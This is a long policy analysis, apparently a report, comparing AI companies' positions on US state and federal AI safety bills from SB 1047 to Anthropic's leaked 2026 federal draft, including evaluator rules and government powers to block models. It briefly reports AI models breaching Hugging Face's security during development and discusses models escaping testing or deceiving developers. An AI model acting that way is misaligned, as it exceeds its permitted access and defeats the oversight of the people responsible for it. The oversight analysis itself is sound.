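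This criticism is right about the penalties. The final bill would have let the Attorney General fine a developer up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation that caused harm. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum fine would have been $10 million, compared with a critical harm of at least $500 million. The state could also have sought damages, but the same limit on what a company can pay applies to those.

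But the original penalties were not very large either. In the earlier liability example, it took a fine of just over $160 million to make a developer add the safeguard. For a $1 billion model, the June version allowed fines of up to about $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one, so only the later fine could have been large enough. The threat that the amendments removed was therefore useful mainly against repeat offenders and developers of very expensive models. The amended bill kept court orders and published audits, and an order delaying a release could cost a developer more than the fine would have.

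Amodei defended Anthropic's role in a long post in December 2026, after Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote that the company should be judged by its actions. 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers the post and the angry reaction to it. Amodei recalled thinking in 2024 that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive, and that all the large companies hated it far more than they usually hate legislation. He said he personally wrote several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with Wiener's team, drafted most of the July letter and called the governor to restate Anthropic's position.

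This is one participant's memory of events two years earlier, offered in reply to criticism. The letters confirm that Anthropic proposed an alternative and became more favourable once legislators adopted part of it, but they do not confirm the private drafting or the call. They also give a somewhat different reason for the requests. Anthropic wrote in July that its changes could broaden support for the bill, but it mostly argued that the provisions were bad policy. Both reasons could have been sincere, but if Anthropic mainly wanted to win over the governor, it is odd that it never plainly asked Newsom to sign.

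The strategic argument is sound if the original bill had little chance of becoming law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it had a 5% chance and the amended version had a 40% chance. The amendments would then be worth making as long as the weaker bill kept more than an eighth of the original's protection. On those numbers, even someone who disliked most of Anthropic's requests should have accepted them. But nobody outside the governor's office knew the real chances, and a company that wants a weaker bill has a reason to say that a stronger one cannot pass.

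### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 and the Senate gave final approval the next day. Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

In his veto message, Newsom criticized the bill for focusing only on the largest and most expensive models. GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill* reports his concern that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. Fortune (2024) reported that he also thought the bill too broad, since it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted future legislation to focus on AI that is used in high-risk settings, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data.

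The complaint about smaller models has proved fairly accurate. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If so, SB 1047 would not have covered them at its original threshold. The Government Operations Agency could have lowered that threshold, but not the separate requirement that training cost over $100 million. At $2 per chip-hour, training a model with 10²⁵ operations would cost only about $14 million.

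Newsom's proposed remedy, a law about high-risk uses, is less convincing. It would do little about a model that escapes during testing, before anyone has put it to use, or about a person who gets help with a biological weapon from an ordinary chatbot. SB 1047 was meant to address these dangers.

The veto also weakens Amodei's account a little. Anthropic had come to slightly favor the bill, and Newsom vetoed it anyway. His published objections were about which models the bill covered, whereas Anthropic had mainly negotiated over enforcement. The amendments may have helped the bill through the Assembly or made the governor's decision closer, but there is no evidence of either in his veto message.

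Newsom asked a group led by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, to propose new safeguards. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, and her AI startup had raised $230 million. The group's work led to the California report on frontier AI policy, which influenced SB 53. That law, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, kept the compute threshold but dropped the audits and the duty of reasonable care.

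## Company positions across the bills of 2025 and 2026

After the veto of SB 1047, the companies took positions on several more measures, so an outsider can check whether each company raised the same objections in different places and years. An empty cell in the table does not mean that a company had no view or did not lobby.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
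| California SB 53 | Asked to comply through EU or federal arrangements, to avoid duplication (August 2025) | Endorsed it, preferring disclosure to technical mandates (September 2025) | | | |
| EU code of practice | Signed, in support of common standards (2025) | Signed, in support of transparency and accountability (2025) | Signed, but warned that the rules could slow AI in Europe (2025) | Refused, citing legal uncertainty (July 2025) | Signed (2025) |
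| New York RAISE Act | Asked the governor to match California's law, for uniformity (2025) | Supported it, because transparency suited risks that were still unclear (2025) | | | |
| Illinois SB 315 | Endorsed it as part of a common state baseline (by May 2026) | Endorsed it, because self-reporting was no longer enough (2026) | | | |
| Massachusetts proposal | Opposed evaluations every four months, as slow and inconsistent with other states (August 2026) | Supported it, because companies should not judge their own safety (August 2026) | Opposed it, because no testing standards exist (reported September 2026) | | |
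| Senate talks | Supportive, because voluntary commitments are not enough (September 2026) | | | | |

### California's SB 53 and the European code

In a letter to Governor Newsom on August 11, 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state law if it had signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency (*Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, 2025). Companies can voluntarily follow the code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.

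OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the European code and had committed to working with CAISI, the federal testing body, so under its own proposal it would have satisfied California's rules without doing anything new. The code contains real duties, but a federal agreement might have required much less, since Lehane did not say what it would have to include.

Lehane argued that states could not carry out tests that require national security expertise, and that inconsistent rules would help Chinese competitors. Neither the letter nor the public version that OpenAI (2025) posted the next day named SB 53 or criticized any of its provisions. OpenAI's letter on SB 1047 had the same weakness.

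Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, while the legislature could still reject it. Like OpenAI, it said federal regulation would be better than a patchwork of state laws, but the two companies disagreed about what a state should do while Congress did nothing.

Anthropic said SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed, so the bill it endorsed would require few changes from it. It also asked for more than the bill contained, including greater detail about tests and a power for regulators to update the rules. Legislators had removed one such power to satisfy opponents, though Anthropic probably did not want it removed. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law.

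A year later, OpenAI listed SB 53 among the laws it had supported. The 2025 letter does not show that support, and Shopifreaks' *Anthropic pushes states to compete on ever-tougher AI safety rules* (2026), summarizing a Politico report, describes Anthropic as the only leading lab that backed the law. OpenAI may mean that it accepted SB 53 after Newsom signed it, but by then the bill had already passed.

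Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also signed the European code in 2025. Meta refused, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs, so a signature is weak evidence that a company welcomes regulation.

### New York and Illinois

In New York, trade associations made much of the public case against the RAISE Act. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025) reported on a letter in which NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and others objected to a "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime". The legislature passed an audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after months of heavy influence from industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*.

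According to the legal website Terms.Law (2026), OpenAI pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to align the bill with California's law rather than exceed it. Removing the audits brought the bill closer to California's law, but this does not show that OpenAI asked for their removal.

In Illinois, OpenAI endorsed SB 315, which had transparency rules like those in California and New York but went further by requiring annual audits. The endorsement pleasantly surprised Nathan Calvin, whose group had sponsored SB 1047, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. It also set OpenAI apart from much of the industry. NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and another trade group opposed the bill because the field lacked certified auditors and settled methods.

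However, the bill may not have required much of frontier companies. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* describes the endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that such companies did not expect compliance to be burdensome.

By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic openly had different strategies for state legislation. OpenAI wanted "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until these amount to a national standard. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presented the laws in California, New York and Illinois as steps toward that standard. Anthropic wanted each state to go further than the last. Cesar Fernandez, who leads its work with state governments, told WIRED that "transparency and self reporting are no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems.

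### The Massachusetts dispute

Companies disagreed over the Massachusetts proposal because it would have outsiders judge the models themselves, as well as whether a company followed its own guidelines. The Massachusetts Legislature's text would require a large developer to hire an evaluator within 30 days of publishing each risk report, and to have an evaluation at least every 120 days. It would also require an annual compliance audit like the one in Illinois.

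Ryan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Anthropic argued that the industry should not assess its own safety, according to 中财网. Two safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, also supported the AI provisions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

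OpenAI wrote to legislators on August 18 and 19 that Massachusetts should copy Illinois instead, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks legislators feared.

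OpenAI's warning about delay looks weak, because the evaluation clause gives a developer time to hire an evaluator after it publishes a risk report, and the state could not use the findings to halt development. An evaluation could still slow a release indirectly, by occupying the staff who prepare it or by making the company reluctant to launch a model while a critical report was pending. OpenAI would need to explain which of these effects it expects.

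OpenAI's argument for uniform rules is not a reason to prefer Illinois's approach either, because rules would be just as uniform if every state copied Massachusetts. Its remaining objection is either to how often evaluators would examine the models or to a state requiring evaluations at all. OpenAI could have addressed frequency by proposing one evaluation a year, but it proposed a different kind of audit and later said it wanted independent assessments handled federally. Legislators could find out which objection matters more by offering an annual evaluation that lapses once Congress requires one.

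Google objected that no testing standards exist yet, so both the test results and a company's compliance would be uncertain. The trade groups made a similar argument in Illinois, but it was weaker there because the audits do not start until 2028. The argument is stronger against a duty that begins soon, especially for risks such as loss of control, where evaluators disagree about what to measure. Google could address its objection by saying which standards would be good enough and supporting a start date that allows time to write them.

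The opponents also have the easier task. Mendelsohn notes that the House passed its version of the wider economic development bill 148 to 2 without any AI provisions. Negotiators from both chambers were still meeting in December and can drop the AI provisions without a separate vote, so private lobbying could settle the matter and leave almost no public record.

### OpenAI's September 2026 reversal

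On September 9, three weeks after the Massachusetts letters, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. Lehane also endorsed four California bills that the legislature had already passed. His descriptions show who would have new obligations under each bill.

| Bill | What it would do | Who has the main duties |
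|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Set up a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks | The state and the assessors |
| AB 1405 | Require AI auditors to register and meet rules on independence and transparency | Auditors |
| SB 1119 | Require age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots | Companies whose chatbots children use |
| AB 1864 | Require screening that makes it harder to order dangerous genetic material | Gene-synthesis companies and equipment manufacturers |

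Only SB 1119 puts its main duties on AI companies, and it deals with the safety of young people, not catastrophic risk. The two bills on auditors could matter a lot later because a testing law needs qualified evaluators, but as Lehane describes them, neither requires OpenAI to hire an auditor.

The timing also limits what can be learned from the endorsements. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported two days later that the governor had signed laws on independent verifiers and a registry of auditors. OpenAI's support still had some value, because Newsom could have vetoed the bills, as he had vetoed SB 1047. But it would have been more informative while legislators were still deciding the bills' contents.

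Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four bills, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. He did not say which bills he meant or whether OpenAI had lobbied against them. OpenAI reversed its position more clearly on the role of states. In 2025, Lehane had told Newsom that national bodies could do safety testing "that a state simply cannot do". He now wrote that California could help build a national system of independent assessment, although he still preferred that Congress require the assessments.

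In November 2025, OpenAI wanted minimal extra burdens on AI about as capable as the models of that time. But by September 2026, it wanted developers to be required to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and to notify any organization whose security a model had breached during development. The notification rule would cover incidents like the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models, so it would apply to OpenAI as well.

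Lehane's position on the Massachusetts bill, however, was compatible with the August letters. He listed the bill's "independent audits" among the things OpenAI had supported, and the company had accepted the annual audits in August while opposing the more frequent evaluations.

His support for federal rules also leaves open how strict they should be. He said that OpenAI expected to back legislation that "materially raises the safety bar" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. That same week, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the Senate negotiations were the most likely route to a law that year, but that the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, had raised concerns. OpenAI's federal blueprint includes common testing requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology noted, apparently in a review of that blueprint,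 that the evaluator could not block a release.

### Amodei's June 2026 change

Anthropic also changed its position. In 2025 it asked legislators to require transparency, and in June 2026 it asked for mandatory testing and a government power to block models. Amodei's two explanations for the earlier position are not entirely consistent. He says that transparency was the right policy while the risks were unclear, and also that transparency and similar measures "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible".

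The political explanation fits the record better for 2025. In August 2024, Amodei told Newsom that a law should do more than make companies publish safety plans. Models then became more capable, yet in 2025 Anthropic supported laws that required little more than publishing such plans. A hostile Congress and White House can explain why the company asked for less, which new evidence of danger cannot.

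To explain his position in June 2026, Amodei cites policymakers' greater willingness to act and Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability he says "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". In 2024, before the political mood changed, he predicted that stricter rules might soon make sense, which is good evidence that he did not invent the argument to suit the new mood.

Anthropic also attached a condition to preemption, asking Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. The draft in the Senate talks would have overridden state AI laws.

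Amodei has since become more specific about the blocking power. In a December 2026 post, whose full text appears in Chinese in 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), he argued against letting an agency block models at its own discretion. He would rather the agency had to justify each decision, for example in court, because he thinks agencies with unlimited discretion often become less rigorous. He conceded that his position might look like protecting Anthropic's interests. A legislator could ask whether he would let the agency hold back a model while the court decides. If not, a dangerous model could be in use for months before a ruling.

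### Evidence, politics or competitive standing

The evidence of danger grew in 2026, and both companies responded in the same direction. OpenAI published its blueprint after the White House issued an executive order on AI that June. If the Institute for Security and Technology's June review covered this blueprint, OpenAI already wanted mandatory federal testing before the Hugging Face breach in July. The breach may have made the policy more urgent for the company, but it would not have prompted it.

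Politics changed at the same time, so its effect in 2026 is hard to separate from that of new evidence. But the new administration explains OpenAI's earlier retreat from regulation much better than new evidence does. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (March 2025) observed that leading AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to promoting policies for growth and competition with China. Models had become more capable since OpenAI asked for licences in 2023, and the company still described the risks as potentially catastrophic in November 2025.

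The same explanation probably accounts for some of OpenAI's return to regulation. Congress rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and a later attempt to add preemption to a defence bill also failed. PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation* describes technology lobbyists in general as giving up on preventing state rules and asking for consistent ones instead. OpenAI's strategy of reverse federalism fits that change. A company that expects to be regulated has good reason to help write the rules, regardless of what it has learned about its models.

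Competition is harder to assess. Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would handicap its rivals. Anthropic replies that its proposals would not burden startups, but that reply does not cover rivals of similar size. Customers might also trust Anthropic's models more after an outside evaluation.

But a power to block releases could affect Anthropic first if its models are the most dangerous on some measure. In June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In December, Amodei still supported a power to block releases. A company that saw blocking mainly as a way to hurt competitors might have lost interest after the directive.

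On balance, new evidence and an earlier prediction explain much of Anthropic's change in 2026, and politics explains why it asked for so little in 2025. OpenAI's positions have followed the political climate more closely. That is a reason to doubt that OpenAI would keep its current position if Washington turned against regulation again, though it does not make the position insincere.

### Amodei's claims about stronger state bills

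In his December post, Amodei also writes that the passage of SB 53 allowed Anthropic to advance stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that the company played a key role in Illinois.

His account of Massachusetts matches those of reporters, safety groups and Anthropic's opponents, who all describe the company as backing the proposal. Anthropic also endorsed the Illinois bill. It is harder to establish that its role there was "key", because OpenAI endorsed the bill too and either company's support might have been enough.

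Amodei names no bills in the other four states and does not say what Anthropic did there. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported in March that Republican legislators in several states wanted to pass AI safety bills but feared angering the White House. That makes his account plausible but does not establish what Anthropic did. Anthropic could easily settle the question by publishing bill numbers, dated letters or testimony.

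On SB 53, Amodei recalls that Anthropic had prepared a stronger draft and that the bill's authors made concessions so that at least one other large AI company would be neutral. Winshell's report of industry lobbying is consistent with this account. Anthropic's endorsement fits it less well. The company praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, so it does not seem to have settled for disclosure reluctantly.

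OpenAI and Microsoft proposed licences in 2023 that would have given a regulator the power to block a release. Amodei is therefore mistaken when he writes that Anthropic was the first large AI company to support testing and audits that could do so. Anthropic was early to return to the idea, after OpenAI had moved away from it.

### What an outsider can infer from a partial record

Public endorsements are a biased sample of what companies do. Suppose a company lobbies on ten bills, privately helps to stop six that would cost it money, and endorses three of the four that survive. Its public record shows support for three of four bills, although it wanted only three of the ten to pass. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. The enacted laws that a company supported are therefore weak evidence of how much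 regulation it would accept.

Amodei says that Anthropic also did most of its policy work in 2025 and 2026 in private. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the company gave draft legislation to a few congressional offices, and that its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, confirmed this only after someone leaked the text. PYMNTS reports that some organizations that favour tougher rules receive funding connected to Anthropic, so support from safety groups is not fully independent evidence.

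The most informative positions are those a company took while a bill's outcome was uncertain and companies with similar interests disagreed. Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts proposal is one example. Anthropic would face the same evaluations as OpenAI and Google, so either the evaluations would burden it less or it values them more. OpenAI deserves credit for endorsing the Illinois audits while the trade groups were still fighting the bill. Its opposition in Massachusetts suggests that, at least under state law, it will let auditors check whether it follows its own rules but does not want to be required to hire outsiders to judge its models several times a year.

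A new California bill could soon test both companies' positions. On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) announced AB 1, co-sponsored by Encode and the Secure AI Project. The bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026). Amodei promised in his December post to support embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Lehane has said that states should keep raising standards until Congress acts. Legislators have barely begun work on the bill, so each company can still say which provisions it would accept before anyone knows whether the bill will pass.

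## Anthropic's leaked federal bill compared with its public proposals

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing privately to a few congressional offices. Amodei said in December that Anthropic advocates the same things everywhere as in its frameworks and essays, according to the full text of his statement in 凤凰网. The leaked draft is a rare chance to check such a claim.

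### Three texts compared

Anthropic (2026) had published its Advanced AI Framework in June to show governments what it thought a law should contain. Critics of the leaked draft mostly compared it with the FRONTIER Act. LawAI traces the FRONTIER Act to months of negotiation between Representative Obernolte, a Republican who wanted to preempt state AI laws, and Representative Trahan, a Democrat who agreed to work on it after Anthropic announced its Mythos model's cybersecurity capabilities.

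| | Anthropic's framework, June | Leaked draft, October | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | A significant risk of catastrophe despite safeguards, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk |
| Who may block | An agency, or a court at the agency's request | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
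| Burden of proof | The agency points to a listed violation, such as an evaluator's finding | Commerce makes its own case, and the judge defers to nobody | The Secretary must find an imminent risk |
| Evaluators | Published standards, and perhaps licences | Register with Commerce and certify themselves | Need a licence from Commerce |
| State laws | Preempted only by a rigorous federal law, and narrowly | Preempted on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports; states also could not suspend models | Preempted on frontier AI |
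| Updates | Yearly review of which developers are covered, and possibly new agency rules | Commerce could not set standards for evaluators or for safe models | Commerce sets the standards for evaluators |

Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft's harm figures match California's. But California's SB 53 uses them to define the risks that a company must plan for, whereas under the draft the government would have to prove that a risk of that size was imminent before it could stop a model. If tests showed that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, but the work would take a year, Commerce might struggle to convince a judge that the harm was imminent.

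The FRONTIER Act has a milder version of this problem. According to BillTrack50, the Secretary could suspend a model's development or deployment only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines "imminent" loosely, and the Secretary would decide whether a danger met the definition.

Under Anthropic's framework, an agency could seek a remedy if a developer had skipped a required evaluation, or if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access. The remedies include a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the problem. The draft allowed the government to block a release only for the imminent risks in the table, which are far harder to prove than a missing evaluation.

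Anthropic's public position had also put less of the burden of proof on the government than the draft does. In his June essay, Amodei wrote that the release of models should be blocked or reversed if they "do not meet high standards of safety". That resembles aircraft certification, where the manufacturer has to show that a design is safe. Under the framework, the agency could act on an evaluator's finding of significant risk, whereas the draft would require Commerce to prove the danger itself.

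However, the framework had already listed the requirement to go to court among several possible safeguards against overreach. Under the framework, the agency might also impose a provisional remedy in an emergency, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The court requirement alone therefore does not show that Anthropic asked for something different in private.

The provisions on evaluators are harder to reconcile with the framework. In June, Anthropic warned of "evaluator shopping", where companies choose the evaluator that will ask the least of them. It suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, and that a common fund pay them. Anthropic then left these remedies out of the draft, which would let a developer pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. According to the Foundation for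 American Innovation, the FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set minimum technical qualifications and independence rules for evaluators.

Anthropic's framework says Congress should preempt state law only if the federal law meets or exceeds the framework's strongest measures. The draft did not meet that condition, because it had weaker rules on evaluators and narrower grounds for blocking a model.

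The public framework was less strict than the FRONTIER Act on at least one point. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the act counts any loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. Anthropic's framework counts it only if it causes death or injury, although some cases where a model deceives its developer also qualify. The July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models would probably have been reportable under the act but might not have been under the framework.

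### The critics

Charlie Bullock of LawAI objected most to the draft's provisions on evaluators. Without licences or standards, he argued, evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point", as Hashim quotes him. The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors supports his argument. The draft would have required evaluators to tell Commerce about an imminent risk within 72 hours, as the FRONTIER Act would. That duty does little if the developer has picked an evaluator who is unlikely to find such a risk.

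Calvin, Encode's general counsel, was "viscerally angry" about the text. It would have required the court to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm from leaving the model available. Listing only the harms of blocking could only make an order less likely, although the judge would already have considered the danger in finding an imminent risk of mass casualties.

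Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending one on catastrophic-risk grounds. According to Stanciuc, it barred all other agencies and officials from suspending a model. If Commerce did nothing, perhaps because the developer had friends in the administration, nobody else could have stepped in.

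Hashim also criticized the draft for being rigid. It would never have let Commerce set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and because it preempted state laws, only Congress could have strengthened the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent auditing of AI companies, said that a law preempting state safety rules should at least create a federal regime that can evolve. Amodei had himself given a reason for such flexibility in June, when he warned that Congress can take several years to act while AI advances quickly.

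Hashim thought parts of the draft were better than the FRONTIER Act. He praised its provisions on companies' security and said it included ways to handle models that escape containment and risks from automated AI research. These parts could have significantly burdened Anthropic, so the draft was not simply an attempt to avoid all regulation. But Hashim thought its weaknesses mattered more, especially after a summer of incidents had made stronger laws politically possible.

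### Anthropic's replies

Anthropic first defended the draft through a spokesperson, who said it included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A few days later, after the criticism had spread, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, gave a more detailed reply, which Mowshowitz quotes at length.

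Cimino conceded the most on preemption. He promised to revise the text so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He said the draft already preserved liability under state common law and resolved ambiguities in favour of the states, which matches the framework.

Cimino defended the harm threshold as coming directly from California law, but accepted that it was probably time to revisit it. He said the blocking power is large enough to need protection against abuse, though the bar should not be so high that the government never uses it, but he offered no new wording. Mowshowitz thought that Cimino had addressed details without acknowledging the central problem, and that Anthropic seemed content with a compromise that was no longer acceptable.

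According to 凤凰网's text of Amodei's December statement, some congressional offices had asked for the framework in legislative language, and Amodei told his team to go ahead because he wanted to show that Anthropic was serious. He now says the company was wrong to package the language so that it looked like a complete bill, and wrong to make the preemption text so broad. He had not read the draft, because Anthropic was not yet making a major effort to pass a bill. If it had been, he says, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington.

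EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) summarizes this as the team going beyond its intended task. In the full statement, Amodei says the mistakes were ultimately his responsibility.

Amodei's admission about preemption also contradicts his claim that Anthropic's private and public positions do not differ. This might have been an honest mistake, since he could not have noticed a discrepancy in a document he had not read. But congressional offices received the text as Anthropic's proposal and could not have known that the company's chief executive might disagree with parts of it.

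### Whether to stop a model before a court decides

Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to suspend a dangerous model before any dispute over the decision is resolved, mainly because some AI accidents could be impossible to undo, while a company can switch a suspended model back on. He takes seriously the risk that the government could abuse this power, and would let companies challenge a suspension quickly in court.

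An example with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that a dangerous model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of causing $100 billion of harm, an expected loss of $100 million a day. Suspending a safe model costs $50 million a day. If q is the chance that the government is right about a model, stopping it while the court decides is better when

q × 100 > (1 − q) × 50

which means a q above one-third. The speed of the court does not affect this figure, but it does affect how much a mistake costs. If the court takes 60 days, wrongly suspending a safe model costs $3 billion and leaving a dangerous one running costs about $6 billion. If it takes two days, the losses are only $100 million and $200 million.

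People who fear political abuse in effect believe that q is low, because they expect officials to bring cases against companies the officials dislike. Someone who trusts the officials, or thinks a catastrophe could be far worse than $100 billion, will want the model stopped first. The disagreement matters less if the court is fast, and Anthropic's idea of a provisional remedy would settle most of it.

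Amodei instead argues that an agency makes decisions more rigorously when it has to justify them, for example to a court.

The history of other regulators partly supports him. The Federal Aviation Administration could ground the Boeing 737 MAX without asking a judge, but following the second crash in March 2019, it did so only after China and the European Union had grounded it. In car safety, a court made an agency stricter. The US traffic safety agency dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in 1981. Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had not justified its decision. The agency issued a new requirement the following year.

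The seat-belt case also shows a gap in the leaked draft. The insurers could sue the agency for being too lenient, but under the draft, Commerce would have gone to court only to block a model, so it would not have had to explain to a judge why it ignored an evaluator's warning. To get the rigour that Amodei describes, legislators would need to make the agency justify decisions not to block a model as well, at least after an evaluator has reported an imminent risk.

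Other cases support Mowshowitz. After about ten years of work, the US Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989. In 1991, a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome option. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* says this decision led the agency to give lower priority to its power over existing chemicals, and helped lead Congress to rewrite that power in 2016. The case concerned a permanent rule, so it is weak evidence about emergency orders. But it shows how a demanding burden of proof can discourage an agency from using a power at all, which is what Cimino said he wanted to avoid.

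Mining is a closer comparison. Under a 1977 law, a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger can order miners out immediately, and the company can appeal afterwards. The same law lets the government ask a court to act against a mine with a pattern of dangerous violations. Inspectors have routinely ordered miners out, but the government did not use its power to go to court over such a pattern until November 2010. That delay does not prove that the court route failed, because the inspectors' orders often made a court case unnecessary. The orders did not guarantee safety, however. Inspectors had repeatedly closed parts of the Upper Big Branch coal mine in the year before an explosion there killed 29 miners in April 2010.

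Cimino compared Anthropic's approach to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that a court can issue a temporary order in such cases before the employer knows about the petition, so that system amounts to "take it down and we argue about it later" with only token court oversight. He has a point. Such an order expires within five days unless the court extends the restriction after hearing from the employer. A judge who had to decide every technical question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators would find it much harder to act that fast.

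These cases support court review, but not the version in the draft. A better design would let Commerce stop a model for a week or two, during which Commerce would have to give its reasons to a court. The stop would end automatically unless the court upheld it. The Fable and Mythos withdrawals in June show that the government can already take models down without such safeguards, so a formal power could give companies more protection than they have now.

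### Possible reasons for the weaker draft

Anthropic had good reason to fear abuse. By June, it was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk, as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports. Amodei published his essay on June 11, and the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models the next day, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026).

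People with no stake in the company share some of the concern. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, calls the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued for information about the government's unpublished framework for reviewing models.

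Fear of abuse can explain why the draft relied on courts and denied the Commerce Department deference. It might also explain why the draft did not require licences for evaluators, since a hostile official could withdraw the licence of any evaluator that gave Anthropic's models a good report. But it does not explain why the draft would take away states' power to suspend a model, because the threats to Anthropic had come from the federal government.

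Cimino said the draft did not replace export controls, which the government had used to restrict Anthropic's models in June. If so, the draft's ban on suspensions by other agencies was narrower than Stanciuc's summary implies, and the Commerce Department could have restricted the models in the same way again.

Commercial interest would explain more of the provisions. Undemanding evaluators, a high bar for blocking and weaker state powers would help a company that makes its money by releasing models. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would presumably dislike a law that made it easy to halt its main product. Commercial interest is a weaker explanation for the draft's security duties and for the framework, which Anthropic published while already preparing to sell shares.

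Cimino suggested that a bill needs preemption or some other restraint to win votes from members of Congress who have deep reservations about any AI law that does not limit state or federal regulation. That could account for the preemption text, but it explains the rest poorly. Obernolte, a Republican, had already backed licensed evaluators and emergency orders in July, so Anthropic did not need to offer less to attract a first Republican.

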